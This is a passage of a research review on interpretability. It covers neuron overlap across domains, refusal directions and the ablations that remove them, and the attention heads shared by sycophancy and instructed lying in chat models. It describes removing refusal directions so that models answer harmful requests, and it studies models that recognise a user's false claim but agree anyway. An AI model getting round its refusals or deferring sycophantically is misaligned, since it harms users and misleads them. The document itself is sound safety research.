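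| Domain | Its neurons ablated, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons ablated, tasks elsewhere | Neurons from elsewhere ablated, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation, because losing its neurons barely affects other domains, and vice versa. The differences for social reasoning could be due to chance. The overall average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Many of those pairs are close variants, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words.

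For example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they ablated the language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Ablating the physical reasoning neurons instead led it to draw the wrong conclusions, though its sentences were still grammatical.

The contrast depends on how many neurons count as important. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Larger sets overlap more by chance and also include more neurons that many tasks use.

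Similar prompts might also explain some of the grouping. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which failed the reasoning tasks, and found little grouping apart from language. They also measured how similar the prompts were in meaning. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than this similarity predicted, although the strictest measure of similarity accounted for much of the difference.

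The researchers did not separately control for answer format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case. They also selected neurons only at the last position before the answer. Some of the overlap could therefore come from neurons that help the model answer in that format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes a similar problem.

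The experiment in that 2026 paper found heads that mattered for both symbolic and ordinary-language prompts, but both tasks required a yes or no answer. The heads might have weighed the evidence in both tasks, or they might only have helped to produce the "yes" or "no".

Showing that two domains rely on different mechanisms also doesn't show that the tasks within one domain share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found that the edges of grammar and vocabulary circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other (a median of 0.15) than with those of circuits for reasoning and factual recall (0.11). The language circuits did group together in transfer tests, so they may use similar computations in different places, although most of the transfer scores were low.

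### The same head with a different task

Examining what a part's output represents can distinguish cases that measuring overlap cannot. Yang, Li and colleagues studied two ways of asking for the same thing in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026). An instruction prompt might be "The capital city of Japan is", while an example prompt might pair England with London and Korea with Seoul, then stop after Japan.

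Yang and colleagues converted each attention head's output into the words it most favoured. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, favoured words for the task instead of the answer, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two prompting styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

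Related tasks also shared many of these heads. One head favoured "cities" in both styles of prompt about capitals, but "companies" in prompts about who makes a product. Anyone who counted only shared heads would have concluded that it did the same thing in both tasks.

Yang and colleagues therefore patched the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt containing only the country's name. Outputs from either style of capital-city prompt made the model more likely to name the capital. Outputs of the same heads from prompts about currency, a related task, did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the two styles share a task signal, and that the signal is more specific than the heads that carry it. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of performance on the task. The two styles don't share everything, since earlier researchers had found another kind of task signal that comes from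 mostly different heads in each style.

### The overlap that a claim of sharing must beat

A claim that weapons refusals and fraud refusals share a mechanism needs a comparison with unrelated tasks. If $O(W, F)$ is the overlap between the weapons and fraud circuits, and $\bar{O}(W, U)$ and $\bar{O}(F, U)$ are their average overlaps with circuits for unrelated tasks, then

$$\text{excess overlap} = O(W, F) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\bar{O}(W, U) + \bar{O}(F, U)\right]$$

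The circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so an overlap of 0.60 between two component circuits would be only 0.04 above that average. An overlap of 0.13 between two sets of neurons would be better evidence of a shared mechanism if unrelated tasks overlapped by 0.03, because the excess would be 0.10.

Random circuits are a weaker comparison. Hanna and colleagues report that nearly all their overlaps were significantly higher than those of circuits with randomly chosen edges, even for tasks with little in common. Makou and colleagues compared each of their word-copying circuits with 100 random ones. This is a sensible way to check that a search has found something important, but it cannot show that the important parts belong to one kind of behaviour.

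The compared circuits should contain similar numbers of heads, MLP blocks or neurons, because large sets overlap more by chance. They should also come from similar layers. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a model with a million would share about one neuron. If both sets came from the same few layers, with 100,000 neurons in total, they would share about ten. The reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found were similarly concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

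The researcher should use one search method throughout. Li and Subramani tried two methods, and the component circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. One of the methods gave more than twice that overlap between circuits for different tasks.

An ablation should pass the same comparison. Removing the parts found with weapons requests should reduce fraud refusals more than removing the same number of similar parts found with an unrelated task, and it should leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. At least one unrelated task should have answers in the same form as a refusal, such as an apology that the model can't open a file because the user forgot to attach it. If the parts common to weapons and fraud refusals matter just as much for that apology, they probably have more to do with declining politely than with recognising harm.

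## Refusals across types of harm

Most research on how models refuse compares directions in activation space instead of attention heads or neurons. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Removing the resulting "refusal direction" made the model answer many requests it would normally decline, and adding it made the model decline harmless ones. This suggested that a single mechanism produces every refusal.

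But their harmful requests covered many kinds of harm. An average over weapons, fraud and hate speech keeps what those requests share and weakens what is specific to each. A geneticist who pooled all white-flowered plants would likewise learn little about how many genes were broken. Later researchers have found more than one direction and distinguished a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse.

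### Several directions, and what independence means

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions without averaging. They adjusted a candidate direction step by step until adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and answers to harmless requests stayed much the same. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole sets of directions that worked. Each set forms a cone, which contains every direction of the form

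$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. The cones had up to five dimensions in every model tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose.

Five directions at right angles might seem to mean five mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles and have length 1, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the amount of $r$ unchanged:

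$$r^\top(x - v\,v^\top x) = r^\top x$$

However, this is only guaranteed at the point where the researcher makes the change. Suppose an activation has 2 units along $v$ and 1 unit along $r$, and the next layer adds half of the amount along $v$ to the amount along $r$. Normally the amount along $r$ rises to 2. If the researcher removes $v$, it stays at 1 in both layers. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two refusal directions at right angles weakened the other in later layers.

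They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed at every layer $l$ under study:

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

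The researchers found several directions that came close to this standard and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. They concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

That conclusion goes further than their test supports. Suppose one detector responds to weapons and another to fraud, and both send signals to the same later step, which decides whether to refuse. Removing the weapons signal would not change the fraud signal, so the two would be representationally independent even though both refusals need the same step. The combined removals don't rule out a shared step either. If that step adds up the signals and refuses when the total is high enough, each removal lowers the total.

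Directions can also look different while acting through the same components. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used three methods to obtain refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities between directions were 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced each direction's circuit, the set of connections that carried its effect to the output. For any two directions, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit was also in the larger one. Each direction also kept most of its effect when restricted to another direction's circuit, while random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of it.

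This transfer test succeeds, but it compares methods of finding a direction rather than kinds of harm. It also traces the effects of an artificial intervention through the network, and an ordinary refusal might take a different path.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The evidence for a separate detection stage comes mainly from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A chat prompt usually has a few marker tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker token.

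The informative cases were those where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Accepted harmful requests had activations like those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but more like those of accepted harmless requests at the last marker. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

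Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. To test whether each direction did this by making the model judge the request harmful, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The normal answer for a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

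It has a weakness, though. A reader on LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words of refusal. The low cosine similarity is not decisive either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) dropped a similar claim of separate features after finding that refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests had exaggerated the difference.

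A later attempt to repeat the question test gave mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harm direction, which reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama result did not reproduce in a comparison with random directions of the same size, where the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The study's causal evidence therefore rests on the Qwen model.

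Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left their internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged. They suggest that this could explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request often weakens its other refusals. The training may damage a late step that all the refusals share, without changing the separate detectors for each kind of harm.

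If so, weapons refusals and fraud refusals have separate mechanisms early in the network and a shared one later.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of refusal categories. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, using both harmful requests and requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as a question that assumes the model has a body. For each of 11 categories, they averaged activations over 32 requests that called for a refusal and subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones.

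In Gemma, directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Repeated samples from a single category gave directions with average similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences between categories. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and unclear requests.

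A similarity of 0.5 does not by itself show that two refusals share anything, because for most categories the researchers subtracted the same pool of harmless requests. Any peculiarity of that pool would make the resulting directions more alike. A fair baseline would be a direction for something unrelated to refusal, such as requests for poems, calculated with the same harmless pool.

The researchers then added each direction while Gemma responded to 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half did not, and the researchers chose them so that the unmodified model was right exactly half the time in each group. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for a refusal and 93% to 100% of those that did not.

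At those strengths the directions could hardly have differed, because the model was refusing almost everything. The results at lower strengths are more informative. Correct and mistaken refusals also rose together there, whichever direction the researchers added, although the directions for missing abilities and unclear requests took effect more gradually. The one clear exception was in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at their starting level of about 50%.

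Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob. By the genetic standard, the effect of adding a direction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Adding one produces refusal even when everything else is intact, so it resembles a dominant mutation, which is unsuitable for a complementation test.

Removing directions provides better evidence, and the results were less uniform. Removing a general safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but about 30% to 50% of refusals remained in the categories for missing abilities and unclear requests. Those refusals seem to depend partly on something other than that direction.

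In a second test, which pooled the categories, most single-category directions affected only a minority of refusals. In Gemma, the general safety direction affected fewer than 2%, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect in the first test. A direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories affected most refusals in all three models. The researchers take this as a sign of a common core, which is plausible because averaging over categories tends to cancel what is specific to each. Removing a single direction that only partly matches the core would leave some of the core signal behind, perhaps enough to cause a refusal, so the weak effect of single directions is not good evidence of separate mechanisms.

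### A shared core with specific additions

Joad and colleagues analysed the directions using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few features out of thousands. They ranked features by how much more often each one was active on correctly refused requests than on correctly answered ones. A feature active on 80% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7.

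A small group of features ranked highly in all or most categories. Many others ranked highly in only one or a few, such as features for harassment or for requests in a format the model can't handle. The features selected for a category could largely reconstruct its refusal direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. The directions may therefore differ because they combine shared features with category-specific ones in different proportions.

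The common features are limited evidence of a shared mechanism for two reasons. First, the researchers measured them immediately before the model began its answer, when the refusal was probably already determined. Features that represented only an upcoming refusal would be common to all the categories even if separate mechanisms produced the refusals. Second, some common features had different interpretations in different datasets. A feature might seem to represent harm in a set of dangerous requests but missing abilities in another set, so it may not have the same function in both.

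The specific features seem to affect how a model refuses. Gemma normally objects on moral or legal grounds when asked how to steal money from an old lady. When the researchers added the direction for unsupported requests, Gemma replied that it was a text-based AI and had no body. They tested each direction on 25 harmful requests and had another language model classify the explanations. The table shows the most common kind of explanation Gemma gave.

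| Category that supplied the direction | Commonest explanation | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Six categories of safety and content policy | Harm or ethics | 56% to 100% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Harm or ethics | 60% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | Lack of ability | 100% |
| Unsupported requests | Lack of ability | 100% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request | 76% |
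| Questions with no determinate answer | Lack of ability | 92% |

The pattern was weaker in Llama. Its direction for requests that treat the model as human led most often to explanations about harm, but in only 48% of replies.

### Two refusals in Gemma

A smaller study used ablation to separate two of these styles. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to disclose its own instructions. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.252. The unmodified model refused or deflected every request of either kind. The researchers then ablated 250 features associated with each kind.

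| | Harmful requests refused | Requests about its instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 100% | 100% |
| Features for harmful requests ablated | 55% | 100% |
| Features for its instructions ablated | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed neither rate. These results are only tentative evidence of a double dissociation, because each figure comes from just 10 to 20 prompts and the drop to 35% is partly a change of wording. The software counted refusals by looking for certain phrases, and Gemma had mostly swapped formal refusals for vaguer deflections. When a language model judged how far each answer complied, the second ablation had a small effect that could have been due to chance.

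Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-request direction while Gemma was declining to reveal its instructions. Gemma usually still declined, but its use of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. So the harmful-request direction seems to carry information about the wording of a refusal as well as its cause.

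The researchers considered whether Gemma has two separate circuits for these refusals or two classifiers that feed a common refusal step. They favoured separate circuits because the two ablations had different effects at different depths. But in a late layer, ablating the features for harmful requests also made Gemma more compliant with requests about its instructions, which they attribute to shared machinery for producing the language of refusal. Two classifiers with a common refusal step would also produce separation in the middle layers and overlap near the output, so the results do not clearly favour separate circuits.

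### How particular harms might reach a common signal

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, detectors for different harms seem to converge. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden backdoors in software, are active mostly in ordinary text. They feed into more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, mainly in conversations with a user, and those feed into features for refusing. This may be because the model learned about separate harms from its general training text, and later fine-tuning connected them to a common signal for harmful requests. However, the refusal features fall into several loose groups, so the last stage may not be a single mechanism.

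Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a related pattern in the same model. They gave it 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% after the researchers added statements suggesting that the user intended harm. Internally, it still usually distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

A single feature, normally active when the model declines a request and suggests something safer, caused much of the change. Suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. The same feature interacted similarly with features for requests to commit fraud and for lists of medical symptoms. Suppressing one harm-detection feature at the right answer did not reliably restore accuracy, and the researchers suggest that detection may be spread over more features and layers. These are preliminary results about withholding answers, which may not work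 the same way as open refusal.

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched MLP blocks for refusal circuits for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual requests. They report that the circuits for these five categories also overlap substantially. This overlap is harder to interpret, because unrelated tasks can share many components too.

The search method may have added to the overlap. To find each circuit, the researchers compared two runs of the same harmful request, one followed by the opening words of a refusal and the other by the opening words of a helpful answer. Because the request didn't change, the comparison was better suited to finding parts that respond to words of refusal than parts that detect crime or hate.

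They also used the circuits to strengthen refusals, which gives some evidence of transfer. A change made with crime requests raised refusals of such requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, and refusals on SORRY-Bench, which tests many kinds of harm, from 75.0% to 95.2%. Crime is a large part of that test, so the overall rise does not show how much the change affected each of the other categories.

Some models may have the opposite arrangement, with shared detection and separate later steps. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, in English and five Indian languages. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. In the middle layers, the harm direction for English had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for the Indian languages. The experts most associated with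 harmful requests overlapped by 0.43 between English and the Indian languages in a middle layer, but by 0.03 in the last layer, about the level expected by chance.

The harm direction was also nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal. But when the researchers repeatedly added it while the model wrote its answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, compared with about 13% when they added a random direction. So a signal can cause a refusal even if it points in a very different direction from the activity that produces the words.

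This study compared languages rather than kinds of harm, and the overlap between experts is only a correlation. Still, it shows why researchers should not assume that detectors are always separate and decisions are always shared.

### What information a refusal uses

A shared decision step could also respond to different information in different models. Reblitz-Richardson compared refusals with moral judgements in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using 42 pairs of similar requests that led to opposite judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request into the other and measured the change along the model's refusal and judgement directions. The copied part was first limited to one direction from a set that distinguishes moral from neutral text, then expanded to include more of them. The table gives the effect as a fraction of the effect of copying the whole activation.

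| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more of the moral information continued to affect judgement, but its effect on refusal levelled off. Copying only a direction for harm had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm. The evidence is modest, because the overall difference between refusal and judgement was not statistically reliable, and OLMo refused even the most severe requests only about 17% of the time.

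The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where copying the moral information had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgement, compared with 0.59 on refusal for the harm direction alone. Llama's refusals seem to depend on broader moral information, so a cross between damaged Llama models might not predict the result in OLMo.

### Crosses that could distinguish the accounts

None of these experiments combined two damaged copies of a model, so they leave open whether weapons and fraud refusals meet at a common decision step. To find out, a researcher could prepare four defective copies of one model:

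- **W** has an early lesion that removes only weapons refusals.
- **F** has an early lesion that removes only fraud refusals.
- **L** has a late lesion that the researcher located using weapons requests alone.
- **T** has been fine-tuned on fraud examples and no longer refuses either kind of request.

L provides evidence even before any cross. If the two refusals share a decision step and L has lost it, L should refuse neither kind of request. If the routes are separate throughout, L should still refuse fraud. Losing both refusals would not prove that they share a step, though, because the lesion might have hit two neighbouring parts, or a part that the model needs for any polite apology.

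The researcher would then check that each copy still refuses normally when combined with an intact copy, before combining the copies in pairs with a shared residual stream. The predictions below assume that if there is a common decision step, fine-tuning damaged it in T.

| Copies combined | Refusals to measure | Separate detectors, one decision step | Separate routes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
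| W and F | Both kinds | Both return | Both return |
| W and T | Weapons | Return | Return unless T has lost the same early part as W |
| L and T | Fraud | Do not return | Return |
| L and T, cis control | Fraud | Return | Return |

Combining W and F would show whether the method can restore refusals at all, though it would not distinguish the accounts. Combining W and T would help locate the damage in T. If weapons refusals return, T must still have the early part that W lacks. If they do not return, the researcher should run the cis control for that pair too, to check for a shortage.

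The main test pairs L with T. If refusals share one decision step, neither copy can supply it, so fraud refusals should return only in the cis control. If they use separate routes, L still has everything needed to refuse fraud, so fraud refusals should return in both this pairing and the cis control.

If L alone has lost both refusals, a failed cross may still mean that both lesions damaged two neighbouring parts, like the worm mutations that affected both *unc-17* and *cha-1*. The researcher could look for other late lesions that remove only weapons refusals or only fraud refusals. Finding both kinds would be strong evidence against a single decision step, while repeatedly failing to find them would make a single step more likely.

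Fraud refusals should return in the L and T cross whether the routes are fully separate or share a detector and have separate later steps, as in the invented model with one harm detector. The cross therefore cannot distinguish these two cases, but early lesions would help. If the detector is shared, an early lesion found with weapons requests should also remove fraud refusals, and the researcher should be unable to make W and F.

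For weapons and fraud, the L and T cross seems more likely to fail, because the refusal directions are more consistent and harm signals survived fine-tuning. Recovery seems more likely if the researcher replaces fraud with requests that a model declines because they are unclear or beyond its abilities, since many of those refusals survived removal of the general safety direction.

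## Lying and sycophancy: shared heads, separate directions

Correcting a user's mistake may take two steps, much like refusing a harmful request. The model has to recognise that a claim is false and then contradict the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, could come from a failure at either step. If a model recognises the mistake and agrees anyway, its sycophancy looks a lot like lying, and the two might share a mechanism.

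Two papers seem to disagree about whether lying and sycophancy share a mechanism. One found that the same attention heads matter for both, while the other found that even two kinds of sycophancy have separate directions. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers compared different behaviours.

### Five behaviours that are easy to confuse

Take the false claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a model that answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally.

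- **Factual evaluation:** the model judges whether the statement about Sydney is true or false.
- **Instructed lying:** a prompt tells the model to lie, and it names Sydney.
- **Sycophantic agreement:** a user believes the capital is Sydney, and the model agrees.
- **Genuine agreement:** a user believes the capital is Canberra, and the model agrees.
- **Praise:** the model flatters the user, whether or not the user is right.

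In factual evaluation, a model that labels a false statement "false" is being honest, although the first of the two papers calls this task "factual lying".

### The same heads in twelve models

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared attention heads in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the factual prompts, the model has to say whether a proposed answer is true or false. Half of the proposed answers in each set are wrong. For each head $h$, Pandey measured how much its average output at the end of the prompt differed between the two halves:

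$$w_h = \lVert \bar{o}_h^{\text{ wrong}} - \bar{o}_h^{\text{ right}} \rVert$$

Pandey ranked the heads by this score for each task and compared the two lists of top heads. Each list's length was about the square root of the total number of heads, so two random lists would share about one head. The real lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

However, both comparisons contrast wrong answers with right ones, and neither separates the prompts where the model gave in from those where it corrected the user. So the overlap is good evidence that the same heads respond to false claims in both settings, but weak evidence about what makes a model agree with those claims.

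Pandey also ranked the heads for instructed lying in seven models. One prompt told the model it was a dishonest assistant and should assert a particular wrong answer, and the other told it to answer truthfully.

| Model | Heads in each list | Shared by sycophancy and factual evaluation | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
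| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Unrelated tasks often reuse components, so these overlaps need to be compared with a baseline. When Pandey replaced the factual task in Gemma-2-2B with another that required judging correctness, 13 heads were still shared, but only 5 were shared when the new task required no such judgement. Sentiment and topic tasks gave overlaps of four to seven times chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness. The overlap between sycophancy and factual evaluation is therefore well above the baseline, but the overlap with instructed lying in Gemma-2-2B is 6 heads, only one more than with the control task.

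Evidence from individual connections is stronger. Pandey used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one head sends to another head or to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on factual evaluation. Across 216 connections common to sycophancy, factual evaluation and instructed lying, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. The results in Phi-4 were similar. But a few very strong connections can produce a high correlation by themselves, so these figures don't show that nearly every connection has the same role in each task.

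Patching whole heads one at a time gave mixed results. In Gemma-2-2B, 10 of the 15 heads with the largest effects on sycophancy were also among the 15 with the largest effects on factual evaluation. The overlap was 11 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Pandey then tried opinions with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In Gemma-2-2B, 4 heads ranked highly for opinions as well as for the two factual tasks, where chance would give fewer than 0.1. In Llama-3.3-70B, 29 heads did. But the opinion direction was almost at right angles to the factual one, with a cosine similarity below 0.14, whereas the sycophancy and factual directions had similarities of 0.44 to 0.73 in the six models Pandey tested. Ablating the heads common to all three tasks changed agreement with opinions only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. The same heads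 apparently send different signals for facts and opinions.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions barely changed, going from 69% to 70%.

If both tasks depended on these heads, the lesion should have damaged both. Under the test for pleiotropy, the result is evidence against a part that both tasks need, even though the heads were among the most responsive in both. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. On this account, the damaged model can still identify Sydney as the wrong answer, but doing so no longer leads it to contradict the user.

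That is a reasonable reading, but there are others. Factual evaluation may have backup heads that sycophancy lacks, or the shared heads may simply promote words of disagreement. When Pandey converted the shared direction in Gemma into words, one end corresponded to "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other to "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Removing a push towards "no" would make the model accept more false claims, and probably more true ones too. The total score on true-or-false questions could then stay the same, if the model got more true statements right and more false ones wrong. Separate scores for true and false claims would help rule this out.

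The same lesion gave weaker support in Qwen3-8B. Factual accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would score the same, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Sycophancy fell by 61 percentage points, whereas it rose in Gemma. If the heads suppress deference in Gemma, they seem to promote it in Qwen.

Another experiment makes the Gemma result harder to interpret. Pandey ablated every attention head in Gemma-2-2B, then restored the shared heads in order of importance. With only two restored, the model agreed sycophantically on 58% of prompts, compared with 32% for the intact model on the same test. The shared heads can apparently produce sycophancy when most of the network is missing, even though they prevent it when the rest of the network is working. Because a model with almost no attention is so unusual, the lesion in the otherwise intact model is probably better evidence of what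 these heads normally do.

Pandey reports no test of instructed lying under the lesion. This is a serious gap in a paper about a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying, since the task that survived the lesion was factual evaluation. The existing lying prompts would not be ideal for this test because they name the wrong answer, so the model can obey by repeating it without recognising that it is wrong. A better prompt would require the model to come up with a false answer itself.

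The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Pandey removed directions instead of heads from Mistral-7B. Removing the factual direction reduced sycophancy by 14%, but removing the sycophancy direction did not weaken the model's performance on the factual measure. Pandey then trained the model to disagree with users who were wrong. Afterwards, removing either direction reduced the other behaviour, by 22% and 18%. The two directions are therefore not independent, but Pandey did not test instructed lying either.

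### The failure at 70 billion parameters

Lesioning the shared heads had little effect in the largest models. When Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, sycophancy rose by 3.5 points, which could easily have been chance. In Llama-3.3-70B it rose by 3 points. But patching activations from prompts with correct answers into the same heads restored about 13% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs in both models, while patching random heads restored almost nothing. In these models, the heads are sufficient to shift the answer but do not appear to be necessary.

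Pandey's explanation is redundancy, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the total and other parts of the network may compensate for their loss. This is plausible given what happens in smaller models, but Pandey did not identify the compensating parts. Ablating them together with the shared heads would test the explanation directly. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey also suggests that sycophancy started too low, at 3.5%, for the ablation to have much effect. This is less convincing, because the ablation should raise the rate, and removing the sycophancy direction from the same model raised it by 27 points.

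These two models began from the same base weights, and Meta changed only the later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of heads shared with factual evaluation fell only from 57 to 51. The later training may have changed how the model uses its recognition of an error more than the recognition itself. Similarly, fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing seems to leave its recognition of harm in place.

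### Steering agreement and praise separately

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise using nine datasets of simple sums and factual statements, such as translations or which country a city is in. They varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise, and kept only questions the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. They found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting averages in the usual way.

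In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered after layer 30. The model therefore represents agreeing with a true claim differently from agreeing with a false one, even when the wording is the same. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

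The researchers then steered three models by adding the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, or subtracting the one for genuine agreement. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
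| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separable, at least in the two Qwen models. It is weaker evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are separable from each other. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with essentially every correct claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall. A single direction controlling both kinds of agreement could therefore produce the same results, because increasing it would only make the model accept more false claims, and decreasing it would mostly make the model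 reject correct ones.

A harder benchmark avoids most of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. These effects are smaller, but they are better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can vary separately.

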